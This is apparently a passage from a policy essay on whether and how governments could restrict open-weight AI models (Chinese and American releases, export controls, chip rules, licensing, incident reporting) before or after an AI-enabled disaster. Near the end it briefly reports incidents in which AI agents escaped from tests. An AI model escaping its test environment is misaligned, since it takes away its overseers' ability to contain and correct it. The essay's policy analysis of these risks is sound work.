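The June order was the kind of strong reaction that Alexander predicts in his Astral Codex Ten essay. But no harm had occurred, so the order is also evidence that governments sometimes act early. It is weak evidence that they will act on the right models, since it didn't restrict any open model.

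The contrast between June and July suggests that whether governments restrict a model depends as much on who would be hurt as on how frightened officials are. The June order hurt one developer and its customers. Restrictions on Chinese open models would have hurt the many American companies that use or host them, and those companies had powerful allies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. After a disaster, they would still have the same reasons to oppose restrictions, though their case would be weaker.

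OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face, an event that Alexander cites as having provoked a reaction. In the weeks that followed, officials were debating what to do about Chinese open models, mainly because of commercial rivalry and the alleged copying, although they also cited cybersecurity. This gives little reason to expect that the first serious incident will lead quickly to a ban on open releases. It doesn't fully test Alexander's prediction, however, because nobody has yet traced a mass-casualty attack or a multibillion-dollar hack to an open model.

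### Releases from other countries

An American ban on publishing weights would not currently reduce the capabilities available to the public, because the best open model is Chinese. An August article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would probably not slow Chinese developers. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build a frontier model, so they would build on Chinese open models instead of American ones.

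Banning Americans from using Chinese models wouldn't solve the problem either. Companies would mostly obey, but a hacker in another country could still download the model and attack an American hospital with it. Even inside the United States, a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). Export controls on American open models would do little about misuse at home, and they would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, according to another Just Security article.

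A joint ban by the United States and China would be far more effective. The two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI and, by one count, developed all of the 50 top-ranked models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The French company Mistral is the only developer elsewhere consistently described as close to the frontier. The two governments could therefore stop nearly all dangerous open releases until computing became cheap enough for developers in other countries to catch up.

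China has begun to write the rules it would need for its half of such a ban, before any disaster has happened. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that let AI write and modify malicious code by itself. A spokesperson said that such technologies could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state groups acquired them, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Critics of open weights worry about the same danger.

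However, the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. Exports involving open-source development would get automatic licences, so they could go ahead once the exporter registered them. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the controls on large models would cover those that were trained on officially sensitive data and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. GLM-5.3, the open model that has come closest to Mythos Preview at building exploits, is well below 2 trillion parameters by any published estimate, so the controls would not cover it unless it ranked in the top ten.

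The registration requirement may matter more than the exemptions. It took effect on the day of the announcement, while the ministry was still collecting comments on the draft, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. It is not yet clear what counts as exporting an AI model. But if publishing weights does, the Chinese government will know about releases in advance, and it could end automatic approval after a disaster.

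### The remaining levers

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The table lists the main points where a government could step in after a disaster, including some unrelated to exports.

| Where a government can act | What it could achieve | What it would miss |
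|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Make the model and altered copies harder to find | Copies on private computers |
| Cloud companies | Stop suspicious customers from running large models | Models small enough to run on private machines |
| Chips | Slow the training of the next model | Models that already exist |
| Developers | Delay or prevent the next release | Developers in other countries |
| Police and intelligence agencies | Catch people who misuse a model | People who leave no traces |
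| Defences | Make attacks fail whatever model the attacker uses | Organisations that are slow to adopt them |

Hosting sites would need to remove altered versions of a model as well as the original file. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times, National Law Review reports, and roughly 40 per cent of new altered models on Hugging Face are built from one of them.

For the largest models, governments could intervene more effectively through cloud companies. Kimi K3 needs at least 32 H100 chips, so most people who wanted to misuse it would have to rent them, and the cloud company could ask who they were. White House officials have discussed allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept legal liability. But Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that too much pressure on the big cloud companies would push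 start-ups towards "sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Criminals would have even more reason to use those providers. Identity checks on cloud customers would not work for smaller models, such as the small version of GLM-5.3.

### Slowing the next foreign model

Limiting access to chips is the only way the United States can slow the development of Chinese open models without China's help. American rules already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule in November to close this gap.

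Since 19 November, a data centre anywhere in the world has needed an American licence to provide a Chinese-owned company with computing power from restricted chips equal to more than about 750 H100s. The rule can apply even to chips already installed in foreign data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Training a model for a Chinese company on rented computing power also requires a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

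The chip rule could delay major releases by months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, says Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but might now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases. A person familiar with the company said that gap could grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing, which would put Kimi K4's release around the middle of 2027. Both companies' difficulties also come partly from American developers' efforts to stop them from copying closed models, so any delays couldn't be attributed to the chip rule alone.

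If a slower schedule meant that the danger from open models doubled every eight months rather than every four, a ban 12 months after the warning would leave the public with models that make attacks about 6 times as effective, instead of 16 times. The chip rule is meant to protect America's lead over China, but it would also give a slow government more time. It would do so only if it were in place before the disaster, because a rule adopted afterwards can't stop the release of a model that has already been trained.

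It also doesn't stop people from running models they already have. The threshold of 750 H100s is more than 20 times the number needed to run Kimi K3, and the rule covers companies from China and certain other countries, not criminals.

Chinese developers are looking for ways round the rule. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe, where the rule also applies, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the pressure could eventually make Chinese developers less dependent on foreign chips. Restrictions that Washington imposes now might therefore have less effect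 by the time a disaster happens.

The rule may not survive in court either. The export bureau used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its control, and it supported a bill that would have given it authority over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's powers.

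### Powers to have ready before a disaster

The most direct way to keep a dangerous model private is to require its developer to get permission before publishing it. The United States doesn't require this. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that even the Biden administration's controls on model weights applied only to closed models. After a disaster, officials would have to write a new rule for open models, and developers could challenge it as a restriction on free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system.

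A government could shorten the delay by passing the law now and using it only if a test or an attack shows that it is needed. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks. In August, the US government finalised a voluntary framework for the most capable models, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the framework wasn't published, so outsiders can't check how it treats open models.

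Governments could require permission to release a model's weights without permanently banning such releases. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggests that if open models catch up with closed ones, governments should require a period in which defenders can use a new model before its weights are released. Tse and colleagues argue that open models need stricter limits than closed ones at release, because a later fix reaches only the users who choose to install it.

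A government also needs to find out what happened. RUSI wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before serious criminals use them routinely, so that police have the guidance, contacts and technical skills they need. Without a developer's records, investigators may have to get evidence from a suspect's computer or from a company that rented him computing power, and either could delay the discovery that AI played a part.

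Victims and developers may know about an incident before the police do. After the year's incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory reporting and for government power to investigate serious incidents before the next one happens. A reporting duty would give governments earlier warning. If models' effectiveness at causing harm doubled every month, acting three months earlier would leave the public with models an eighth as dangerous as those it would otherwise have.

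### When a late ban still helps

Supporters of waiting can reply that even a late ban is useful, because it stops public models from getting more dangerous while closed models keep improving and defenders keep using them. After a few years, criminals' models could be too weak to get past the defences.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that a ban takes effect when open models make attacks 16 times as effective, and that better defences then halve the attackers' chance of success every year. Over the next four years, the five attackers a year would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of at least one success. If open models instead kept improving, doubling the effectiveness of attacks every four months, the chance would be about 51 per cent, even with the same defences. Even a ban that came a year late would therefore be well worth having. But if the public already had models that made attacks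 8,000 times as effective, the first success would probably come before the defences had improved.

The reply also holds only if the public models stop improving. A ban can't prevent people from training existing models further, as Z.ai did to make GLM-5.3, or from connecting them to better tools. Few criminals have Z.ai's computing power or skill, but if such changes doubled an attack's effectiveness every year while defences halved it, the danger would stay where it was when the ban began. The ban would fail sooner if it left out China.

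Hacking is the more hopeful case. A model that has stopped improving can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program, and defenders with a better closed model can find most of them first. They can also check new software before anyone installs it. Patching is slow, and some old machines will never get a patch, but the old model can no longer break into a patched computer in the same way.

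A model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2027 will be just as able to do so in 2035, because the biological knowledge an attacker needs doesn't go out of date. Defenders would have to rely on checking DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines, which could take years. So a ban on open models with dangerous biological abilities has to come much earlier than a ban prompted by hacking, yet a biological attack is the disaster least likely to be preceded by a smaller one that serves as a warning.
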